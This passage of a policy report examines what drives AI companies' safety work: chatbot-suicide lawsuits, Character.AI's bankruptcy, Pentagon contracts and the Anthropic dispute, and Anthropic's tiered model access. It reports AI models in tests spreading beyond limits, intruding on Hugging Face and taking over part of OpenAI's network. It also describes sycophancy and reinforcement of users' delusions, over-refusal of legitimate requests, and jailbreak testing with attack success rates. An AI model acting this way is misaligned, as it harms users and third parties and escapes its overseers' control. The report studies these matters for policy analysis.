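| Longer-term repair | Sycophancy tests before launch | New classifier in under three weeks | Wider monitoring and stricter isolation |

Suppliers did not respond faster to more severe incidents. The Hugging Face attack was a real intrusion into another company's systems, but almost eight weeks passed between the first observation and the shutdown of the tests. Amazon's bypass caused no known harm, yet it led to the fastest shutdown. The difference partly reflects how hard each fix was. Anthropic could switch off a model, while OpenAI had to find out what thousands of automated actions had done to its network. The early signs at OpenAI also look clearer in hindsight, but the people on call on 27 June knew that a test had spread beyond its intended limits and let it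 continue.

Publicity better explains the GPT-4o rollback, since complaints were spreading just as OpenAI decided to act. OpenAI also had private feedback from users, so the public complaints may not have been decisive. Publicity explains less of the response to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI began halting the tests before it connected them to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced. OpenAI acted decisively twice, when its package service crashed and when the models had taken over part of its network. Both times OpenAI itself bore the loss, L in the testing model. Publicity may still have affected OpenAI's disclosure, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit.

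The complainant's identity made the clearest difference in the Fable case. Anthropic disputed the government's evidence but complied within hours because the order was legally binding. The Commerce Department was acting as a regulator, so the case doesn't show buyer power or how Anthropic treats ordinary complaints. The company hasn't said when it first heard from Amazon, so outsiders can't tell how quickly it would have repaired the bypass if the government hadn't intervened.

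## Before and after the lawsuits over consumer chatbots

Since October 2024, families have sued Character.AI, OpenAI and Google over the deaths of relatives who had confided in chatbots. If assurance effort rises with liability, these companies should have worked harder on user welfare once the suits raised the expected cost of harming a user. They did, but journalists, regulators and legislators were often pressuring them in the same weeks.

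### Character.AI

The first of these suits was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, links Sewell Setzer III's breakdown before his death to a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the company's chatbots.

| Date | Legal or financial event | What Character.AI changed | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
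| October 2024 | Setzer's mother sues | Announces tighter limits for minors | National press coverage |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Launches a separate model for teenagers | Texas's attorney general opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | A judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | | |
| September to November 2025 | More families sue | Bars under-18s from open-ended chat by 25 November | FTC inquiry; California's SB 243 becomes law |
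| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle several suits | | |
| October 2026 | Files for bankruptcy on the 12th | | |
| December 2026 | Names the winning bidders on the 2nd | Agrees not to transfer minors' accounts | 42 attorneys general oppose the sale of user data |

Barring minors from open-ended chat was the most expensive of these changes, because it took the main product away from a large group of customers. The attorneys general say that 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21 million American accounts belong to minors. The change came five months after the Garcia ruling but about two weeks after California's governor signed SB 243, so the law may have mattered more than the ruling. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons.

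Even if SB 243 was the cause, liability may have been part of the reason, since the law lets injured users claim at least $1,000 per violation. If 100,000 minors each proved one violation, damages would total at least $100 million. In the bankruptcy, Character.AI estimated its total assets at between $50 million and $100 million, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026).

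### OpenAI

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards were meant to prevent. The company also promised parental controls.

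| Date | What OpenAI changed | Lawsuits and other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Launches GPT-5; promises parental controls | Raine suit; press coverage; letter from 44 attorneys general to AI companies |
| September 2025 | Launches parental controls; announces age prediction | FTC inquiry; letter from California's and Delaware's attorneys general |
| October 2025 | Updates GPT-5 and publishes clinicians' ratings and rates of distress | SB 243 becomes law |
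| January 2026 | Rolls out age prediction | SB 243 takes effect; seven more suits since November |
| May 2026 | Launches Trusted Contact, which can alert someone the user has chosen | California court has combined many of the suits |
| August 2026 | Launches ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's suit and a subpoena from several states, both in June |
| September 2026 | Publishes MentalHealthBench, developed with over 80 licensed experts | |
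| October 2026 | Publishes its first report on teenagers' use | Eight more states and several private plaintiffs sue |

Some of this work began before the Raine suit. OpenAI says that GPT-5, launched earlier in August, gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that when the company announced a 120-day safety plan on 2 September, it said the work was already under way. But parental controls arrived about five weeks after the suit, so the lawsuit may have sped up existing work.

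The pressures are even harder to separate in 2026. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when it received the multistate subpoena, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). A company preparing to go public wants to reassure investors as well as juries, but investors worry about chatbot deaths partly because of the lawsuits.

### How many users are in distress

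OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first detailed public figures on how often ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. It also compared the October update of GPT-5 with earlier models.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
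| Acceptable responses in automated tests, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Acceptable responses in automated tests, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired responses since GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

Based on these rates and 800 million weekly users, the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures don't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed or helped.

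These rates are also sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 1.2 million of 800 million users are planning suicide, and a detector finds 90% of them but also flags one in every 1,000 other users. It would flag 1.08 million people correctly and about 800,000 wrongly, so the reported rate would be 0.24% instead of the true 0.15%.

The automated scores improved most for psychosis and emotional reliance, the two areas that OpenAI added to its standard tests in October. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. But OpenAI wrote the definitions of a good response used in both training and testing, so the scores probably overstate the new model's performance. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence. The clinicians found a smaller improvement, on different conversations and against an older model, and agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

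OpenAI doesn't appear to have published comparable rates of distress since. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) described new tests that simulate long conversations but gave no new figures. ChatGPT now has over a billion weekly users, so if the rate hasn't changed, more than 1.5 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning.

### Rivals and business products

The improvement wasn't confined to OpenAI. If the lawsuits caused OpenAI's improvement, a rival that nobody sued should have improved less. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated over 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions from eight developers. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of these conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

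Anthropic is a better comparison than Google, which is also facing lawsuits over suicides, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Anthropic doesn't appear to have faced a similar suit over a user's death, so its improvement weakens the case that a developer had to be sued to improve. But Anthropic's lawyers can read the complaint against OpenAI, and a suit against one developer raises the expected cost of the same failure for all of them. Developers also learn from one another's research. The comparison therefore can't show whether Anthropic improved because it feared a lawsuit or because training had advanced generally.

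OpenAI's business products don't provide a clean comparison either, because they share a model with the consumer app. The suits mostly concerned the consumer app, but retraining the shared model also improved the business products. Transluce found that consumer apps weren't generally safer than the APIs businesses use, apart from the banners that direct people to crisis services. Parental controls, age prediction and Trusted Contact are features of the consumer app. Of the changes OpenAI made, these safeguards best fit a response aimed at one market.

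One comparison within the consumer market seems to count against the liability explanation. Companion chatbots were the target of the first suit, yet they did much worse than general assistants in a study of responses to simulated teenagers in crisis. HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* reports that 22% of the companions' responses were appropriate, compared with 83% for the assistants, and that 11% referred the user to specific help, compared with 73%. Many companion apps belong to small companies with little to lose in court, so the result could still be consistent with the liability explanation. A product built to play a character may also be harder to make safe.

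### The case that liability worked

The timing of OpenAI's response is the best evidence that liability drives assurance effort. OpenAI admitted a weakness and promised new controls on the day of the Raine suit, although chatbots were no more dangerous that day than the day before. It also had the conversation data needed to estimate rates of distress among its users long before it published them. If risk had driven its effort, OpenAI would have had good reason to add psychosis and emotional reliance to its standard tests earlier.

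The changes also match the harms that families can take to court. A grieving parent can show a jury the transcript of a conversation about suicide, but a user whose judgment slowly deteriorates after years of flattery has much weaker evidence. Neither company has built anything as elaborate as parental alerts to address that harm.

OpenAI gives a different account, in which the deaths rather than the lawsuits changed the company's timing. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it promised to keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". In its August post, the company said it had planned to write more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so sooner.

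The account is plausible, although a defendant has an obvious reason to give it, since admitting that a lawsuit forced a change could suggest that the earlier product was inadequate. A lawsuit gives a company information as well as legal costs, and managers who cared about users but had underestimated the danger might have reacted to the Raine complaint in the same way. OpenAI had also added tests for sycophancy after the GPT-4o episode in the spring, when the main pressure came from user complaints.

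The lawsuits probably made OpenAI and Character.AI move faster and determined which problems they worked on first. There is much weaker evidence that the companies would have done nothing without the lawsuits.

### Safeguards that may not work

In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, a project of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, published *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which used over 4,000 prompts to test ChatGPT before and after the teen version launched. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, the parents received no alerts. Some other protections got worse after the launch.

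OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The testers said some accounts had been linked for long enough and still did not produce an alert promptly. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered one. Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, a parent who links an account because a child is in immediate danger may be relying on an alert that isn't active yet.

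According to OpenAI's report, published the same day, teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for over three hours without a break. SB 243 requires companion chatbots to give minors a reminder every three hours, which would therefore reach few of them. OpenAI also reported that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many were about to stop anyway.

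A human reviewer checks each Trusted Contact case before ChatGPT alerts the chosen person, and OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. If that is still true, the feature may depend more on staffing than on the accuracy of its detector.

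### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

Suicide usually has several causes, which makes it hard for a family to prove that a chatbot was responsible. In response to the Raine suit, OpenAI raised Adam's mental health and life circumstances and argued that the complaint had quoted his chats selectively. In the Habib case, filed in October 2026, the family's lawyers say the 15-year-old had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death (Tech Justice Law, 2026). That would make causation easier to argue, but the court hasn't tested these allegations.

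Other plaintiffs face different obstacles. In a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy blame ChatGPT more directly, alleging that it designed the schedule on which she reduced the medication keeping her alive, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports.

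The states can avoid part of this problem. Their main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A state generally has to show only that those claims were misleading, which is easier than proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The states also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, so recording a failure carries a real legal risk.

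### What a bankrupt company can pay

Character.AI's bankruptcy is an example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company reported that a new company called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million. Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the Smirks and Pangs bid was in cash.

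The two bids total about $52 million, and AiSeek reports estimated liabilities of $50 million to $100 million. Before the costs of the bankruptcy, the sale could cover nearly all the debts or only about half. A family that sues now would have to compete with other creditors for whatever is left. The earlier plaintiffs were luckier because Google was also a defendant and could afford to settle. The settlement amounts are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's failure.

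The bankruptcy also put users' conversations up for sale. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had asked for nine conditions on the handling of user data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page form for bidders. Character.AI later said no minor's account or data would go to Smirks and Pangs, but adults' chat histories will move with the platform.

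The court plans to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. Buyers in this kind of bankruptcy sale can usually take the assets free of most claims against the seller. If the judge approves, the chatbots will stay online under an owner that is liable for future injuries but probably not for past ones.

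## The Pentagon as a dominant buyer

Lawsuits gave families some influence over the companies that make consumer chatbots. The Pentagon can influence suppliers more directly by offering a contract, moving its work to a rival or, as it did with Anthropic in 2026, trying to cut a company off from every other military contractor. If buyer power drives assurance effort, suppliers should have worked hardest on the claims the Pentagon cared about and given way on the restrictions it disliked.

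### The 2025 prototype contracts

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The Pentagon may have committed much less at the start. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists OpenAI's June award at up to $1,999,999, about 1% of the announced ceiling. For a company of OpenAI's size, $2 million is a weak reason to change a product compared with the prospect of supplying three million military and civilian staff.

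The contract documents that The Intercept obtained show the Pentagon working more closely with AI companies than most businesses do when they buy access to a model. Under OpenAI's standard terms, for example, a freight company with a chatbot has to write its own tests. The Pentagon could give the companies benchmark datasets for military tasks and briefings on missions and threats. In return, the companies would report on their models' performance, forecast the risks of future models and join officials in tabletop exercises that simulate real situations. One aim was to refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment also lets its engineers work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations.

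Shared benchmarks can show a supplier where its model fails at military work. But if the supplier trains on the questions, a high score proves little. The Intercept's account doesn't establish whether the Pentagon withheld any questions, and it includes no test results.

Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticised the military's use of AI companies' safety standards, told The Intercept that the companies have a conflict of interest when they forecast their own products' risks. This conflict is a good reason not to rely on the forecasts alone, but they could still help independent testers decide what to look for.

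### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept obtained an updated version of the 2025 contract, numbered P00003, which calls for OpenAI to provide models with "minimal refusal rates."

The evidence that OpenAI agreed to this is substantial but not conclusive. On 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a separate document recording OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003. The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. But OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase is in their contract, and the government's lawyer withdrew an earlier confirmation and promised to send the correct text. The classified-network contract of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted everything under it.

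OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase, so the document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, even if the supplier never accepted the phrase.

The Pentagon had a legitimate reason to want fewer refusals. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. A filter can easily misclassify a health official's question about a dangerous virus as a terrorist's.

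A low refusal rate is a poor target. Suppose analysts send a model 1,000 requests, of which 980 are lawful and 20 seek illegal surveillance of Americans. A model that refuses exactly those 20 has a refusal rate of 2%, while one that refuses nothing has a rate of zero and so fits the phrase "minimal refusal rates" better. A sounder contract would set separate limits on how often the model refuses lawful requests and how often it answers unlawful ones. The Pentagon would then have to specify what the model should refuse.

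### Speed as policy

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January, four weeks before the OpenAI document. In it, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. A supplier that accepts this language can't use its contract to forbid anything the law allows.

The strategy also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wanted to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification. This could mean running the same tests faster or running fewer, and the board's power to waive rules makes running fewer easier. That power seems to extend to Directive 3000.09, which requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, since a directive isn't a statute. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a list of what the board has waived.

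Hegseth wrote, as a general rule, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He gave no estimate of either risk and made no exception for the most dangerous tasks. He may be right for some tasks. If a new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one, spending six months testing it allows mistakes that the new model would have avoided. But if assurance effort followed risk, the acceptable delay would be longer for a targeting tool than for a tool that handles travel forms.

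The strategy requires officials to track how quickly projects deploy AI and how much people use it. They must also arrange for suppliers' latest models to reach the military within 30 days of public release, and treat this as a "primary procurement criterion". Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that effort will shift towards speed unless somebody measures reliability just as closely. The strategy does call for one new kind of test, benchmarks for "model objectivity", which Hegseth tied to concerns about ideological bias.

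He also told officials to buy systems with parts that other companies can replace. This makes the Pentagon's threat to switch suppliers more credible, so it should increase buyer power over time.

Security checks still take place, however. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil about six months after OpenAI announced that it would, well beyond the 30-day target for new models.

### The dispute with Anthropic

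Anthropic was an established military supplier when the dispute began. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's rules for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

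In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the demand. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential.

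Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to transition. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI signed its classified-network agreement the same day. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

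Hegseth's threat put far more than a $200 million contract at risk. Many of the companies that use or resell Claude also work for the military, so Anthropic stood to lose much of its civilian business as well. An ordinary customer can't threaten a supplier's other business this way, however much it spends, so the case is partly about government power. The government's lawyers later narrowed the threat by telling the court that the supply-chain designation didn't stop contractors from using Claude for non-Pentagon work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website.

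The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under one law was illegal and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. That law concerns sabotage by adversaries, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

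The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in April the court refused to suspend the designation, contrasting the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with judicial interference in the military's AI purchases during a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found sufficient grounds to treat Claude's continued use in Pentagon systems as a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

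Anthropic has therefore won one case and lost the other. On 13 October, it asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling against it, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. The court doesn't appear to have decided yet.

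Meanwhile, the Pentagon was replacing Claude. In May it announced its classified-network agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to rivals by 10 September and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said users of Maven, the military's main data and targeting platform, liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael was defending his own decision, and speed and popularity don't show that the replacements make fewer mistakes.

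The move also revealed limits to the Pentagon's power, since even a very large buyer finds it hard to drop a supplier whose product it can't quickly replace. Michael called the Pentagon's earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that Central Command had used Claude to help identify targets in Iran despite Hegseth's ban. Lin also cited news reports that the NSA began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

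### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic control of the military. Voters elect the president and Congress, but not the heads of AI companies. Michael said Anthropic proposed at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon call the company for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer responding to a missile attack can't wait for that call. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. Khlaaf, usually a critic of military AI, also worries about private companies making decisions about warfare that belong to states.

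Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons is that frontier models are, in Amodei's words, "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets without people. The Pentagon didn't accept his offer to work together on improving them. Anthropic's argument is about assurance, and good test results could overturn it. A developer that knows how its model fails is well placed to make such an argument, although Anthropic doesn't appear to have published tests of Claude in autonomous weapons.

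Its objection to mass surveillance is different because more testing wouldn't answer it, since a more accurate system would be better at surveillance. Amodei argued that the law hasn't kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

DW reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's two limits would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do. Hegseth objected that the limits would give a company a veto over military operations. "Veto" is too strong, since Anthropic couldn't technically enforce its rules and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Still, the two sides could have disagreed about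 what counted as mass surveillance, perhaps in the middle of an operation.

OpenAI's agreement shows that the Pentagon could accept some limits. The contract allows all lawful purposes, but on 2 March OpenAI announced an addition that bans intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that the government buys. This ban is close to what Anthropic wanted. OpenAI also runs and updates its own filters, so it has more technical control than Anthropic had.

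OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker because it bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract fixes the limit to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes won't loosen it. But the limit still permits whatever those policies allowed, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

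### Grok's public failures and military adoption

xAI's model, Grok, had serious public failures while the Pentagon was adopting it. In July 2025, less than a week before the prototype awards, the public version praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf attributes this to a change that xAI had made to the model's hidden instructions. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and some children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. On 12 January, during that scandal, Hegseth announced that Grok would run on Pentagon networks.

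According to press reports in February, staff at the General Services Administration tested Grok 4 and found it too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate. The Pentagon nevertheless agreed to use xAI's models on classified networks, and Grok joined GenAI.mil in August. The advocacy group Public Citizen has requested records of how federal agencies approved Grok. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published any tests of Grok's answers.

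The images are weak evidence about a tool that helps staff write reports, because the military version may have different features and filters. The Hitler episode matters more because xAI had changed its public model's behaviour with a few lines of instructions, and Michael's memo on Anthropic warned that a supplier could alter its model's behaviour during military operations. Yet the Pentagon designated only Anthropic a risk. The military may control the instructions in its own version of Grok, but Anthropic couldn't alter its deployed models either.

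A developer can in theory lose its business in other markets because of a consumer scandal. This didn't happen with Grok, perhaps because the people harmed were outside the Pentagon and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

### What the Pentagon wanted more of and less of

| Subject | What the Pentagon sought | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Data security | More | Anthropic passed 18 months of vetting; ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok cleared Impact Level 5 |
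| Availability | More: several suppliers and no remote shutdown | The Pentagon signed up eight companies for classified networks; Anthropic already had no way to shut down deployed models |
| Newer models | More: updates within 30 days of public release | No public record of how often suppliers meet the target |
| Objectivity | More: benchmarks as a criterion for buying | No public results |
| Suppliers' limits on use | Less | OpenAI accepted all lawful purposes, with some limits; Anthropic refused and lost the work |
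| Refusals | Less, at least in a proposed contract | OpenAI says it rejected the wording; Anthropic's government models refuse less with classified material |

In June, NSPM-11 extended the demand for availability to every supplier of national security AI by banning unapproved shutdowns and changes. The rule matters more for OpenAI than it did for Anthropic, because OpenAI can still update its filters after deployment.

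These demands fit the buyer-power explanation well. The Pentagon pushed hardest for what protects its own data and operations, and it pushed against limits that mainly protect other people. Suppliers mostly complied, although OpenAI kept its filters and Anthropic gave up the business. The evidence on suppliers' own effort is weaker. For example, government staff did the vetting for Anthropic's clearance, and nobody has published what the company spent preparing for it.

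### Did the Pentagon's own tests fill the gap?

Removing a supplier's safeguards doesn't have to make a system more dangerous if the buyer tests it well. The Pentagon knows its missions better than any AI company, and its staff can use classified material in tests.

The best public evidence that the Pentagon does such testing comes from Anthropic's lawsuit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cloud companies and the Pentagon run security tests and independent evaluations of each new Claude model before approving it. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and with a baseline. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work. The court's account relies on Anthropic's evidence, which the government didn't dispute. It shows that military testing covers a model's behaviour as well as its security,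 but it doesn't include how many mistakes the Pentagon tolerates or whether any model has failed.

Officials have been much less open outside court. In 2025, DefenseScoop asked how they had vetted the four companies' models before awarding the prototype contracts. A defense official said the Pentagon would assess risks during the prototype work, but declined to elaborate. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, thought officials should at least have described how they would work with the companies on testing. He added that the government could learn much more if it had a model's raw weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, but Anthropic said it doesn't share its weights.

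Tests before deployment also can't replace monitoring afterwards, because a model could pass every accuracy test and still help someone carry out illegal surveillance. Commercial Claude has filters that can detect a harmful conversation and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. Government staff may review the scores, but there is no public evidence that anyone does.

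The Pentagon's own testing has therefore probably replaced some of the supplier's work on reliability, but there is little sign that it has replaced the supplier's safeguards against misuse by military personnel. Cuts to the independent test office make that gap harder to close. The Banks-Gillibrand bill would give officials more information about known flaws, but that information would come from the suppliers.

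### Britain's graded approach

A military buyer can reject a supplier's limits and still demand more evidence for dangerous uses. Britain's Ministry of Defence moved toward demanding such evidence with JSP 936, its November 2024 directive on "dependable" AI. The directive makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry. Teams must assess ethical and technical risks throughout a system's life, and the riskiest projects need higher-level approval.

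JSP 936, the British defence ministry's AI directive, resembles the graded standards for aircraft software more than it does Hegseth's strategy, because it requires more scrutiny when the possible harm is greater. It also leaves decisions with the government, so it avoids the Pentagon's main objection to Anthropic's limits. But Britain buys far less AI than the United States and probably has less power to make an American developer run special tests. British officials may have to run those tests themselves or rely on what the developer has published. The ministry doesn't appear to have released an assessment of any frontier model under the directive.

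## How the most capable models are divided into access tiers

Britain's directive requires more scrutiny for riskier military projects. AI developers have begun to apply a similar idea to access. They give the public a version of a model with strict safeguards and vetted users a version with fewer. Each version is an access tier, and developers call a tier for vetted users "trusted access". The best-documented example is Anthropic's pair of models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

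### One model, two products

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable's classifiers screen for hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. If one fires, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. For Mythos users, Anthropic removes only the safeguards that block work in their field. Security teams work without the cyber safeguards but keep the biology and chemistry ones, and the plan for biologists was the reverse.

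Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. In biology, Anthropic's models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic responded by sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus.

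In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's cyber safeguards. This is one of the few public measures of assurance effort based on staffing rather than published tests. Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Participants spent over 1,000 hours on about 100,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, although SC Media reports that they found two that worked on particular tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak after brief testing.

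In another test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a simple hacking task and could rewind whenever a safeguard blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8, the model that takes over the riskiest requests. The design is therefore safe only if Opus isn't capable enough to do much damage. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the developer and blogger paddo (2026), reports that when Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 before releasing it on 1 September, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

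Anthropic deliberately sets the cyber classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Many bypasses unlock only requests inside this margin, so an attacker can get past the classifier and still obtain nothing dangerous. The margin also causes false alarms for ordinary users, and it was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Claude model.

At launch, Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions on average. This average doesn't show which users were affected most. If 4% of sessions involved security or biology research and every one triggered a fallback, the average would still be below 5%. Most people affected would also be innocent. If one session in 100,000 came from a serious attacker, a 5% fallback rate would divert about 5,000 sessions for every attacker session.

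### How access widened

The restricted tier began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that protect critical software access to an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. The project started with about 50 partners, including large technology, cloud and financial companies, and then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

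| Date in 2026 | Access to Mythos | Changes to Fable |
|---|---|---|
| June | Glasswing partners move to Mythos 5, which Anthropic suspends within days on a government order | Fable 5 launches |
| August | Enterprise customers can have Mythos scan their code, without prompting it directly | Biology fallbacks fall by about 85% |
| September | Mythos 5.1 goes to US organisations only; the first life scientists join | Fable 5.1 can look for software flaws but not write exploits; cyber safeguards interrupt coding sessions about 60% less often |
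| October | Security program gets three tiers, the lowest open to individuals | |
| November | Mythos 5.2 launches on the 9th | Fable 5.2 launches the same day |

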